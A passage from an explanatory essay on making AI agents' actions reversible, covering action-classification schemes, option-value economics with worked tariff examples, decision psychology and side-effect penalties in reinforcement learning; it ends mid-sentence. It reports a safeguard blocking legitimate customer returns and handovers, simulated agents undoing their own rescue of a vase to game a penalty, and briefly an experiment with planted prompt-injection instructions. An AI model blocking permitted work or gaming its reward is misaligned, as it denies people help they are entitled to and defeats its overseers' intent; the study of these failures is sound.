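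A separate experiment tested whether the classes would stop harmful actions. Researchers took 2,158 recorded runs by agents using one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and worked out where different rules would have made the agent pause for approval. In some runs, attackers had planted instructions in material the agent read, and the researchers could tie 29 successful attacks each to a specific action. A simple rule that required approval for everything except reads would have paused 18 of those actions. The rule based on the classes would have paused all 29, with only nine more requests for approval across 1,209 ordinary runs (1,904 compared with 1,895).

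All 11 extra catches, which make the trade seem good, depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the figure fell back to 18. The classes also did not reduce interruptions for users, which would have been a main reason to prefer them to the simple rule.

### Searching for a way back

A registry records someone's judgement that an action can be undone. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead built software that looks for a way to undo each change an agent is about to make.

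A human curator first describes how each tool's effects can be reversed. There are five possibilities:

- T1: another tool exactly reverses the effect.
- T2: the tool can reverse its own effect while some condition holds.
- T3: another tool compensates for the effect at a named loss, such as a fee.
- T4: the tool uses up something that nobody can replace.
- T5: the effect reaches someone or something outside the system.

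When the agent proposes one or more actions, the software reads the current state of the database and works backwards from the last action. It looks up an undo for each one and checks any conditions attached to it. It then returns either a complete reverse sequence or the first point where the search failed.

The software then scores each step between 0 and 1. A T1 step gets a weight *w*, the curator's confidence in the description. A T2 step gets *w* if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A T3 step gets *w* × (1 − loss), and T4 and T5 steps get 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks anything below 0.80. Suppose a curator is 0.95 confident that an agent can rebook a cancelled flight, and rates the extra fare as a loss of 0.1. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the agent may cancel the flight. If the loss were 0.2, the score would be 0.76 and the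 software would block the cancellation.

Scoring a sequence by its least reversible step is sensible, because nine easy reversals don't make up for a single impossible one. But the score is only as accurate as the curator's numbers, and the software never runs the reverse sequence to check that it works.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest models' scores fell by more than 0.2 on the retail tasks. The search may have contributed little to the airline gains. In a further test, the researchers allowed only T1 reversals. The airline had none, so the software blocked nearly every change, but scores still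 rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the software prevented.

A more serious problem is that POLAR can block actions people use to undo something. It blocked agents 1,745 times, nearly half of them because of an outside effect. It most often blocked one model's attempts to process returns of delivered goods, 150 times in all. Kang and colleagues observe that such requests can be legitimate and that refusing them may explain the retail losses. A return lets a customer reverse a purchase, but POLAR blocked it because the return is itself hard to undo. Handing a customer over to a human agent is also a T5 action, with a score of 0. Any deployer that blocks irreversible actions needs an exception for those that people use to undo something else or to reach someone who can.

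### Counting reversible tools

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) considers users who change their instructions while an agent is still working, and sorts the agent's actions into four classes. *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged. Elsewhere the word means only that repeating an action has no further effect. *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can undo by deleting it. *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can make the result acceptable, as when the agent cancels a ticket for a fee. For *irreversible* actions, such as a settled payment, no compensation exists or it costs too much.

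From these classes they calculate a reversibility ratio for each task:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

If six of an agent's eight tools are idempotent or reversible, its ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. Zhai and colleagues argue that the lower the ratio, the harder it is for any agent to adapt to new instructions. If new instructions conflict with a compensable action the agent has already taken, someone has to compensate for it. If they conflict with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully comply. Better planning doesn't help at that point. These limits follow from the definitions, and they suggest that a designer may gain more from changing the tools than from changing the model.

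The ratio itself is a cruder guide. It counts the tools an agent could use, not what the agent does with them, so an agent that sends one email can have the same ratio as one that sends ten thousand. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, agents planned events and trips and prepared reports, and the researchers changed the instructions partway through. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 5. Their agent went back to the first action that conflicted with the new instructions. Compared with an agent that had known the new instructions from the start, it scored 0.19 lower at a ratio of 1.0, 0.77 lower at 0.75, 0.68 lower at 0.5 and 0.44 lower at 0.25. The gap was clearly wider when the agent had some tools whose effects it couldn't exactly reverse, but it did not widen steadily as the share of those tools grew.

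The scheme also treats email differently from the others. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi rate it R4 if it goes to an outsider, and its POLAR score would be 0. The difference comes from whose satisfaction counts. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the result is acceptable under the user's new instructions. A manager whose agent emailed a salary list to the wrong client may be satisfied with an apology and a request to delete it, but the employees on the list may not be.

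### What the way back costs

An action can be reversible in principle but so hard to reverse that nobody does it. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives two ways to calculate the cost of getting back when actions have uncertain results. The *weak* cost is a best-case figure. The designer finds the lowest-cost route back that might work from each possible result of the action, then takes the highest of those costs. The *strong* cost is the guaranteed maximum cost of a plan for getting back, however its steps turn out.

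Their example is a shopping agent that can search for an item, add it to a cart, remove it, place an order, cancel an order that has not shipped and return one that has. Each action costs 1, except a return, which costs 10. Adding an item can fail if the item sells out first.

| Action to reverse | Result | Cheapest way back | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | Item is in the cart | Remove it: 1 | 1 |
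| Add to cart | Item has sold out | Search again: 1 | 1 |
| Place order | Order has not shipped | Cancel, search, add: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | None |
| Place order | Order has shipped | Return, search, add: 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 | None |

Adding an item to the cart has a weak cost of 1 and a strong cost of 1. Placing an order has a weak cost of 12, since the order may already have shipped. It has no finite strong cost, because getting the item back into the cart means adding it again, which may fail. Each failure requires another search and another attempt, so the total could be 14, 16 or more. If adding the item can't fail forever, the agent will eventually succeed, but nobody can say in advance what the total cost will be.

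These figures depend on what counts as reversal. Here it means restoring the cart to its state just before the order, with the item still in it. A customer who only wants a refund needs no new search, so reversal then costs at most 10. A deployer that sets a spending limit for reversals should say whether it is promising a restored cart or only a refund.

Promises to affected people should be based on the strong cost, but it is often unavailable. Canonaco and colleagues analysed 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems. They found a weak cost for 900 of them and a finite strong cost for only 383. For another 506, they found a plan that would succeed eventually but had no maximum cost, though 504 of these came from a single problem. They showed that 158 actions were irreversible and could not classify 813. Their method searches only some of the possible plans, so reversals with lower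 or better-bounded costs may exist. It also needs a complete map of what each action can lead to, and a benefits office, unlike a puzzle, generally doesn't have one.

### Who can get the reversal

None of these schemes is built around the affected person. POLAR searches the agent's own tools, and Zhai and colleagues measure success by the user's instructions. Canonaco and colleagues add up the burdens of recovery without recording who bears them. Waghmare and Sufi come closest, because they define each class relative to a "principal", the actor whose existing powers are being assessed. In practice that is the agent or whoever runs it, but a designer can reclassify the same action with the affected person as the principal.

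The cost calculation can be adapted similarly by removing every action the affected person cannot take. Suppose the shopping agent charges an order to the card of a relative who has no login for the shop. The relative can neither cancel the order nor return it through the account, so in this example the order is irreversible for her, even though the agent's user could reverse it for 12.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) identifies "no effective repair" in 42 of 695 cases, meaning that the people affected could not undo an action, correct it or get a meaningful remedy. One of its examples is a removal from a waiting list, like the one at the gym. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that designers should describe an undo by its consequences as well as the command, and that a customer should not need access to an employee's agent to correct a record.

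Classifying actions only from the deployer's side can make some look harmless. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts financial agents' actions into twelve classes and rates recommendations as "fully reversible". A bank can withdraw its agent's recommendation to close an account, but if an employee has already acted on it, withdrawing it doesn't reopen the account.

The table below applies the R classes to five hypothetical actions, first for the deployer and then for the affected person.

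| Action | For the deployer | For the affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a record: a council's agent changes a tenant's address in a database that keeps old versions, and no outsider has seen it | R1: staff can put the old address back | R3: the tenant has to notice the error and get staff to correct it |
| Sending a message: the agent emails a tenant's medical details to a neighbour | R4: the neighbour has the details | R4: the neighbour has the details |
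| Stopping a benefit: the agent ends a tenant's weekly payment | R2: the council can restart payments and pay the arrears | R3 during an appeal; R4 if the landlord evicts the tenant first |
| Felling a tree: the agent sends contractors to cut down an old street tree | R2 if the council accepts a sapling as equivalent; otherwise R4 | R4: residents lose the shade for decades |
| Changing a habit: an app's nightly prompts get a user used to staying up late | R3: the company can stop the prompts, but only the user can drop the habit | R3: dropping the habit takes effort that nobody can estimate in advance |

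In these examples, the affected person's class is never lower than the deployer's, and it is clearly higher in the first and third rows. When the two differ, the deployer should use the higher class to decide whether the agent has to ask. The R2 for the tree is the most suspect entry because it depends on the deployer's opinion of what counts as equivalent. An action should be classed as R2 only if the people who bear the loss would accept the substitute.

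A deployer can close some of these gaps. If the council lets tenants see changes to their records and restore an earlier address themselves, the first row becomes R1 for both. The habit is harder to address, even though both sides have the same class, because turning off the prompts only stops the intervention and leaves the user to do all the work of restoration.

An action's class can also get worse with time, as it does when a council stops a tenant's benefit. The tenant can probably recover nearly everything if appeals take two days, but if they take six months, some tenants will have lost their homes before anyone reads the file. A council that doesn't know how long its appeals take should treat stopping a benefit as R4 from the start.

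## Weighing the value of keeping a choice open

Providing a way to undo an action may cost more than it is worth. A council could give its tenants version histories, a staffed phone line and a month's notice of every change, but some of that money might do more good if spent on repairs. It can also make the opposite mistake of leaving out an undo because the average outcome looks good without one. Economists weigh these trade-offs by calculating option value, the extra worth of a choice that people can still change once they know more.

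### Forests, factories and the reason to wait

The idea that keeping a choice open has value goes back to two 1974 economics papers about irreversible development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected that studies of pollution damage treated chance outcomes as certain. They showed that uncertainty about environmental costs justifies more caution towards activities that do irreversible damage. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

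A two-period example shows why. A town can permanently clear a wood for a business park now, or leave the trees standing and decide next year. Clearing now brings in 4 during the first period. In the second period, the park will be worth either 20 more or 20 less than the wood, with equal chances, and the town will know which before that period begins.

- Clear now: 4 + (0.5 × 20) − (0.5 × 20) = 4
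- Wait, then clear only if the park is worth more: (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 0) = 10

The town should wait, although clearing now is profitable on average. In general terms, let *b* be the gain from acting early, let *B* be the uncertain later gain or loss, and let E stand for the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Acting now is worth *b* + E[*B*]. Waiting is worth E[max(*B*, 0)], because the town will act later only if *B* is positive. Acting now is therefore better only if

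*b* > E[max(−*B*, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average loss that waiting would avoid, here 0.5 × 20 = 10. The good outcome doesn't appear in it because the town can still clear the wood next year and collect that gain. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gave an equivalent rule for firms, that a firm should go ahead with an irreversible project only when deferring it would cost more than the information is worth. He later named this the bad news principle.

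Keeping a choice open has option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. Suppose the town will know no more next year than it does today. It will then face the same even chances, so the park will still be worth nothing extra on average and waiting will be worth 0. The town should clear the wood now and take the 4. The option value is the difference between waiting with the information and waiting without it, 10 − 0 = 10. A deployer that postpones an AI system for six months without measuring anything gives up six months of use and learns nothing from the delay. The measurements also have to be relevant to the later decision. The short trials in Gothenburg, for example, did not show which patients would want to keep their pain stimulators.

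Economists later applied the same reasoning to business. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that most investment is largely irreversible but that firms can usually delay it. He and Avinash Dixit gave a standard example in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year, forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $2,200 in today's money, so building now is worth 2,200 − 1,600 = $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the sales are worth $3,000 and the factory costs about $1,455, both in today's money, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (3,000 − 1,455), or about $773. Because waiting is worth more, a manager who checks only whether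 the factory makes a profit will build too soon.

Some evidence suggests that firms do wait in this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* reports that decisions by Canadian copper mines to add capacity fit the theory well. But copper has a public market price, and a mine's owners can learn something just by watching it, whereas a housing association has to investigate to learn whether its repairs agent is helping tenants.

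*The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* shows that if a firm can reverse an investment at no cost, uncertainty has no effect on when it invests, so it has no reason to delay. An easy way to reverse a decision can therefore take the place of a long wait before making it. In practice, reversal takes money or effort, and it doesn't always work for the people who need it.

### A worked example

Suppose an energy supplier's AI agent chooses tariffs for households and is considering a new one-year tariff for a household that didn't ask for a change. There is a 60 percent chance that the tariff suits the household's electricity use and saves the household £100 over the year. Otherwise the household pays £120 more. The supplier has three choices.

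It can switch the household now on a contract with no way out:

(0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 120) = 60 − 48 = £12

It can wait. After six months of meter readings the agent will know whether the tariff suits, and it will switch the household only if so. Half the saving has gone by then, but there is no risk of harm:

(0.6 × 50) + (0.4 × 0) = £30

Or it can switch the household now and keep a way back, which costs £10 to build. If the tariff doesn't suit, the first bill shows this after six weeks, when the household has lost £15. Moving it back costs another £20:

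(0.6 × 100) − 0.4 × (15 + 20) − 10 = 60 − 14 − 10 = £36

The reversible switch is the best option, partly because a household that the tariff suits gets the whole year's saving. The household also learns in six weeks on the tariff what would otherwise take six months of readings. The town with the wood had no such option, because it could not clear the trees temporarily to see how people felt.

The £36 depends on every harmed household getting back to its old tariff. Some won't open the bill, or will open it and not understand it, or will give up after an hour on hold. If only half of the harmed households obtain reversal, the other half lose the full £120, and the average loss among those harmed is (0.5 × 35) + (0.5 × 120) = £77.50. The reversible switch is then worth

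60 − (0.4 × 77.5) − 10 = 60 − 31 − 10 = £19

which is less than waiting. For any share *s* of harmed households that obtain reversal, the value is

60 − 10 − 0.4 × [35*s* + 120(1 − *s*)] = 2 + 34*s*

Setting 2 + 34*s* equal to 30 gives *s* = 28/34, or about 82 percent.

| Share of harmed households that obtain reversal | Value of the reversible switch | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £36 | Better than waiting |
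| 82% | £30 | Equal to waiting |
| 50% | £19 | Worse than waiting |
| 29% | £12 | Equal to switching with no way out |
| 0% | £2 | £10 worse than switching with no way out |

An engineer who tests whether the undo works will find that it does and put the value at £36. But choosing the right row of the table requires counting the people who needed the undo and didn't get it. It is quite plausible that well below 82 percent of those who need it get it, given how many of the Montreal patients wanted their pain stimulators removed and still had them.

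The formula also relies on averages, so it gives every harmed household the same loss of £120. If the households that lose most are also the least able to work through a complaints line, the reversible switch is worth less than the formula implies. The formula sets the cost of switching back at £20, but that cost is often uncertain and sometimes has no upper limit. The total is also the same whether the supplier or the household pays the £20, although the difference matters to the household.

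### Delay has victims too

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A household that the tariff would have suited loses £50 by waiting six months and never gets it back. For some of the Parkinson's patients who lost their stimulation because of an infection, the wait for a new implant was life-threatening.

This is a good objection to treating delay as the safe choice, but the calculation still works because it can include the benefit lost by waiting. If waiting preserves a share *k* of the benefit, it is worth £60 × *k* in the example, which gives the £30 above when *k* = 0.5. If *k* is below 0.6, the reversible switch is better than waiting, provided everyone who needs reversal gets it. If *k* is below 0.2, even the irreversible switch is better than waiting.

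An unbiased estimate of *k* is harder to get. People who lose money on a bad tariff complain, but a household that missed a £50 saving doesn't know it has anything to complain about. A deployer that learns only from complaints will therefore tend to underestimate the cost of delay, while one that is eager to launch will tend to overestimate it.

Some losses from delay are also worse than their size suggests. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the usual argument for caution holds quite widely but fails when people have a low "elasticity of intertemporal substitution", meaning they are unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. A family that can't pay this month's heating bill may be in that position, because a larger saving next spring won't keep the heating on now.

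### Which options are worth keeping

Every action closes some options. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. The word "irreversible" would be useless for making decisions if it meant only this.

Option value avoids the problem because it gives almost no weight to options that nobody will want. An undo is worth roughly the chance that people will want it, times the chance that they will get it, times the loss they avoid by using it. For the tariff, that is 0.4 × 1 × (120 − 35) = £34, against a cost of £10. Counting the options an agent leaves open is a bad way to judge it, because an agent that keeps every draft of a shopping list preserves hundreds of options that are together worth less than the option to return to a flat.

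Keeping a choice open for one person can also take an option away from another. If a housing association holds a flat empty for six months in case a tenant wants to return, another family has to live elsewhere during that time. The gym could have held a place for the customer whom Andrew's agent removed, but it would have had to refuse that place to someone further down the list. The calculation has to include these people, and a deployer can easily forget them because it has a record only of the tenant who might return.

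Sunstein distinguishes two reasons to worry about irreversible loss. One is option value, and the other is that some things have no equivalent. He thinks option value fits climate change, where people can learn more and adjust, and the second reason better fits the extinction of a species. The distinction matters for AI interventions because the calculations above assume that someone can put a price on what the person loses. That assumption is reasonable for an electricity bill. But if an agent deletes the only recordings of a dead parent's voice, the family may have learned nothing new by next year and still have every reason to want them back. A deployer should protect such things directly, without waiting for an estimate of their value.

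### Whether people are happier when they can change their minds

Psychological research suggests that being able to undo an intervention may harm even people who never do so, which the calculation so far has left out. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) argued that people make peace with things they cannot change but keep finding fault with things they can.

They first ran a photography course for 64 Harvard students. Each student printed two favourite photographs and gave one up. Some could swap prints during the next few days, and the others had to make a final choice. The researchers asked some students to predict how they would feel, and asked others a few days later how they did feel. Those who made predictions expected the chance to swap to make no difference. But students whose choice was final came to favour the print they had kept more than students who could still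 swap did.

The analysis covered only 25 of the students who reported their actual feelings. The gap remained about a week later, after the chance to swap had expired, though by then it was only marginally significant. Gilbert and Ebert excluded the one student who swapped. This may have made the comparison cleaner, but it also means the experiment can't show how much the option was worth to someone who used it.

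The photography students also knew beforehand whether their choice was final, so those with only one chance may have chosen more carefully. A second experiment removed that possibility. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between copies of the two they had ranked third and fourth. They learned only after choosing whether they could exchange the poster within the next month. When some of them ranked the posters again 15 minutes later, those who could not exchange moved their chosen poster up by about 0.7 of a place on average, while those who could exchange hardly moved theirs. Gilbert and Ebert then described the experiment to 89 other students, and 66 percent said they would rather be in the group that could exchange.

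Later research has mostly also found that people are less satisfied with decisions they can reverse. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, calls the evidence for this unequivocal. In *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction* (2022), Li, Ye and colleagues asked 130 students in Shanghai to choose a manager for a fictional company from three CVs. Satisfaction fell among the 64 who could revise their choice, although only three of them did. The students knew that nobody would actually get the job. Before the final rating, they had also answered questions about whether another candidate might have been better, which may have encouraged some of their doubt.

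The likely cause is that people keep thinking about a choice while it is open. *Reversible decisions* (2013) describes experiments in which the faults of the chosen option came to mind more easily when people could still change it. *Keeping one's options open* (2011) reports that an open choice also took up working memory, the capacity to hold things in mind while doing something else. Hafner, White and Handley (2012), in *Spoilt for choice*, found that people who expected to be able to switch drawing tools imagined more alternatives, but not when a mental task kept them busy. Many psychologists explain the effect by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to emphasize the merits of what they have chosen. However, a large attempt across many laboratories to repeat one of that theory's classic experiments recently failed, as Sleegers (2024) discusses in *When replication fails*.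 The attempt used a different procedure from Gilbert and Ebert's, so its failure weakens one explanation of their result more than the result itself.

The evidence that people are less satisfied with choices they can reverse is not unequivocal. The psychologist Rebecca Shiner repeated the poster experiment with 258 students, according to SBS's *Knowing how you decide is as important as the decision*. She also measured whether they were "maximisers", who search for the best possible option, or "satisficers", who stop at one that is good enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* reports that satisficers were more satisfied with a final choice, while maximisers were happier when they could change it. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found that being able to reverse a choice lowered satisfaction when people judged quality,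 and that the effect was weaker for matters of taste. Gu argues in a doctoral thesis that the effect of a sense of finality on satisfaction depends on how the choice turned out.

None of these experiments resembles a typical AI intervention. The students chose for themselves, between options they liked about equally, and little was at stake. Shiner said it was unclear whether her pattern would hold for more significant decisions. Gilbert and Ebert also expected changeability to help when people can't foresee the consequences and a dreadful mistake is fairly likely, as when someone takes a job or a place to live knowing almost nothing about it. A household whose tariff an agent has changed is closer to that situation.

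People might well come to terms with an imposed tariff too, if they knew they couldn't leave it. Gilbert and Ebert note that voters see more strengths in a candidate they opposed once that candidate has won. But a supplier can't fairly count resignation as a benefit to a household that is still £120 worse off.

The research does justify including a small loss of contentment in the calculation. If knowing they can switch back makes each household less content by the equivalent of more than £6, the value of the reversible switch falls from £36 to below the £30 that waiting is worth. Nobody has measured this loss for an AI intervention. A deployer can probably reduce it by telling people once, clearly, how to reverse a change, and then not asking them every week whether they are sure. A short deadline for reversal may not help, because the photography students' discontent seems to have outlasted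 theirs, and it would also shut out people who discover the harm late.

### When precaution blocks something safer

The precautionary principle, in its stronger forms, requires regulators to restrict an activity that might do serious harm, even if the harm is unproven. Sunstein argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that this gives no guidance, because restrictions carry risks as well, so the principle taken literally would forbid them too. For example, a government that is very cautious about new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from patients who need them.

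Something similar can happen with AI. Imagine a hospital that loses one referral in fifty because staff copy them by hand. An AI agent could send the appointment letters and lose fewer referrals, but the hospital forbids agents to do anything irreversible, and nobody can unsend a letter. Some of the patients whose referrals go missing will have cancers that doctors find too late. The manual system also does irreversible harm, but the hospital is used to it. A fair comparison needs the error rates of both systems. The POLAR software made a smaller mistake of this kind when it blocked customers' returns.

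In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defended a narrower principle, that regulators should be willing to pay to keep the ability to prevent an irreversible harm later when they don't know how large or likely it is. This applies the option value argument to law, and it limits caution because the ability to prevent a harm has a finite value. He also noted that precautions can themselves be irreversible, since the money spent on them can't be recovered.

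This seems the better principle, though it is easy to abuse. The company that wants to launch usually estimates what would be lost by waiting, while other people bear the harm if the launch goes badly. A limited trial that can be reversed partly addresses this. If the hospital lets the agent send letters for one clinic, and staff phone those patients to check what arrived, the hospital can find mistakes while putting few people at risk. This works for letters because mistakes show up within days. It works much less well for effects that build up over years, such as dependence on a companion app, because a trial could end with excellent results long before the harm appears.

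Regulators can add to the delay without forbidding anything. Pindyck points to the stability and credibility of policy, since firms that expect the rules to change have a reason to postpone an investment they can't recover. This may hold back a hospital supplier with a safer product as well as one with a dangerous product. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* describes this effect across an economy, where an event with unclear long-run consequences makes waiting more attractive to many firms at once.

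### When an irreversible act is right

An undo isn't worth building if people will almost never need it. In the tariff example, suppose the supplier is 90 percent sure that the tariff suits the household. An irreversible switch is then worth (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 120) = £78, and a reversible one is worth (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 35) − 10 = £76.50. The two are equal at a probability of about 88 percent, and above that the £10 is better spent elsewhere.

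The supplier should be careful with this result. Building the undo wastes £1.50 if the chance really is 90 percent, but leaving it out on the strength of that estimate gives up £24 if the chance is really 60 percent. Unless the 90 percent comes from a good record with similar households, the undo is worth building in case the supplier is overconfident.

Emergencies are the clearest case for acting irreversibly. If a wildfire is an hour from a village, an agent that directs the fire crews may have to send them to cut a firebreak through an orchard. Waiting would preserve almost none of the benefit, there is no reversible firebreak, and anything the crews learn in the meantime will come too late to use. The orchard's owner still has a strong claim to redress. An emergency justifies only the irreversible step it requires. If cutting ten rows of trees would save the village, the agent has no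 grounds for ordering the crews to cut thirty. The deployer should decide beforehand what counts as an emergency, because an agent or an employee in a hurry can easily describe almost anything as urgent.

Pugh's permanent cure is another case, provided that doctors know it works and the patient wants it.

Sometimes the affected person wants an intervention to be permanent. Someone who finds that an AI system has produced fake sexual images of them wants the company to destroy every copy. If the company keeps a backup so that it can reverse the deletion, it keeps the images too, and the person has to go on trusting whoever holds the backup.

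## Training AI systems to keep people's options open

An energy supplier can calculate the option value of a single tariff change, but an AI agent may take thousands of actions that nobody has analysed individually. Researchers have therefore tried to give agents a general preference for states that people can recover from. Much of this work dates from 2017 to 2021 and uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

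### Penalising side effects

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room quickly. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will learn to knock it over, because the reward depends only on how quickly the box gets across. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but can't list everything in the room that the robot should leave alone.

Early proposals did not need the list because they compared the whole world with an earlier or imagined state. In 2017 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents to avoid actions that made it too hard to return to the starting state. The same year, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the world with how it would have been if nobody had switched the agent on.

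Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) of the AI company DeepMind explained the drawbacks of strictly requiring an agent to be able to return to its starting state in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The rule would forbid an agent to make an omelette, because broken eggs can't be made whole again. Turning the rule into a penalty doesn't entirely solve the problem, because an agent that has broken one vase already has the maximum penalty, which doesn't increase if it breaks ninety-nine more.

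### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty that grows with the damage and that the agent can trade off against its reward:

total reward = *r* − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state, and *s*′ is the baseline state the designer compares it to. The deviation *d* measures how far *s* falls short of *s*′, and β sets how heavily to penalize that shortfall. A large reward for the omelette can then outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the time saved by walking through the vase is too small to justify breaking it.

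Their deviation measure is called relative reachability:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over every state *x*, and |*S*| is the number of states. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. If each action has only one possible result, *R* equals γ^*N*, where *N* is the smallest number of steps from *s* to *x* and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the agent cannot reach *x*, *R* is 0. The formula gives the average loss of reachability across all states, counting any gain as zero.

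In a four-state example, a council's agent is tidying a tenant's file, which can be in its folder, in an archive, in a recycle bin or permanently deleted. The agent can move the file from the folder to the archive or the bin, and back again, in one step each way. It can also permanently delete the file once it is in the bin. The baseline is the file in its folder, and γ is 0.9.

| Reachability of | From the folder (baseline) | From the archive | From the bin | After deletion |
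|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Archive | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Bin | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 1 |

The penalty for each place where the agent could leave the file is the average fall from the baseline column:

- Archive: (0.1 + 0 + 0.09 + 0.081) ÷ 4 = 0.068
- Bin: (0.1 + 0.09 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.048
- Deleted: (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.70

The penalty for deletion is at least ten times the penalty for either reversible move, as intended. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for deleting the file, because that frees the most storage, and 0.6 for archiving it. Without a penalty, it deletes the file. With β = 1, deletion is worth 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 and archiving is worth 0.6 − 0.07 = 0.53, so it archives the file. With β = 0.5, the values are 0.65 and 0.57, so it deletes the file.

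The bin gets a lower penalty than the archive, although most tenants would rather have their file in the archive. The difference comes entirely from the last row. Permanent deletion is one step away from the bin, and the formula counts easy access to that state as an option like any other. Relative reachability weights all states equally, whereas option value in economics gives almost no weight to options nobody will want. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that designers could add weights learned from human feedback.

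They tested the measure on gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it, and a slightly longer route pushes the box to the right. Both routes make the exact starting arrangement unreachable, because even after pushing the box back, the agent would be on the wrong side of it. An agent with the older penalty took the shortest route, while one with relative reachability took the longer route.

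These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice. For each test, the researchers chose the value of β that scored best on the designer's true preferences, including those missing from the agent's reward. A deployer who could already compute that score would have little need for the penalty.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline in the example was easy to choose because the file stays in its folder if the agent does nothing. Choosing a baseline is much harder when other people are also changing things.

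One candidate for the baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it makes many of the original states unreachable. The agent could reach its goal just as fast without touching the dish, but with relative reachability and this baseline it took the dish off the belt. A housing association's agent with the same baseline would have a reason to hinder a tenant who wanted to move out.

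The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It avoids this problem because the customer would have eaten anyway, but it can lead an agent to undo its own good result. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent was penalized for deviating from the baseline for as long as the vase stayed intact. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back. Similarly, an agent might book an overdue repair, earn its reward and then cancel the booking.

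With the *stepwise* inaction baseline, the designer compares the actual world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent incurs the penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. To catch delayed damage, the designer also projects both versions of the world forward. Relative reachability with this baseline succeeded in the sushi, vase and box tests.

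The penalty still depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a subtler failure. A robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. The robot is penalised for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so it has no incentive to go back and close the door.

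This failure matters for reversal because an agent trained with a stepwise baseline has no reason to clean up after itself. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both cancel an effect of the robot's own action, but the owner wants the door closed and doesn't want the vase broken. A stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do either. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to a baseline in which the agent has done nothing from the start. That gives the robot a reason to close the door, but their tests did not include the conveyor-belt vase, where a baseline of that kind had failed. Choosing a different baseline seems unlikely to solve the problem alone, because whether an agent should cancel an effect depends on whether anyone values that effect.

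### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals. A designer who specifies the wrong reward can correct it later, but the correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs. Their method, attainable utility preservation, therefore penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals:

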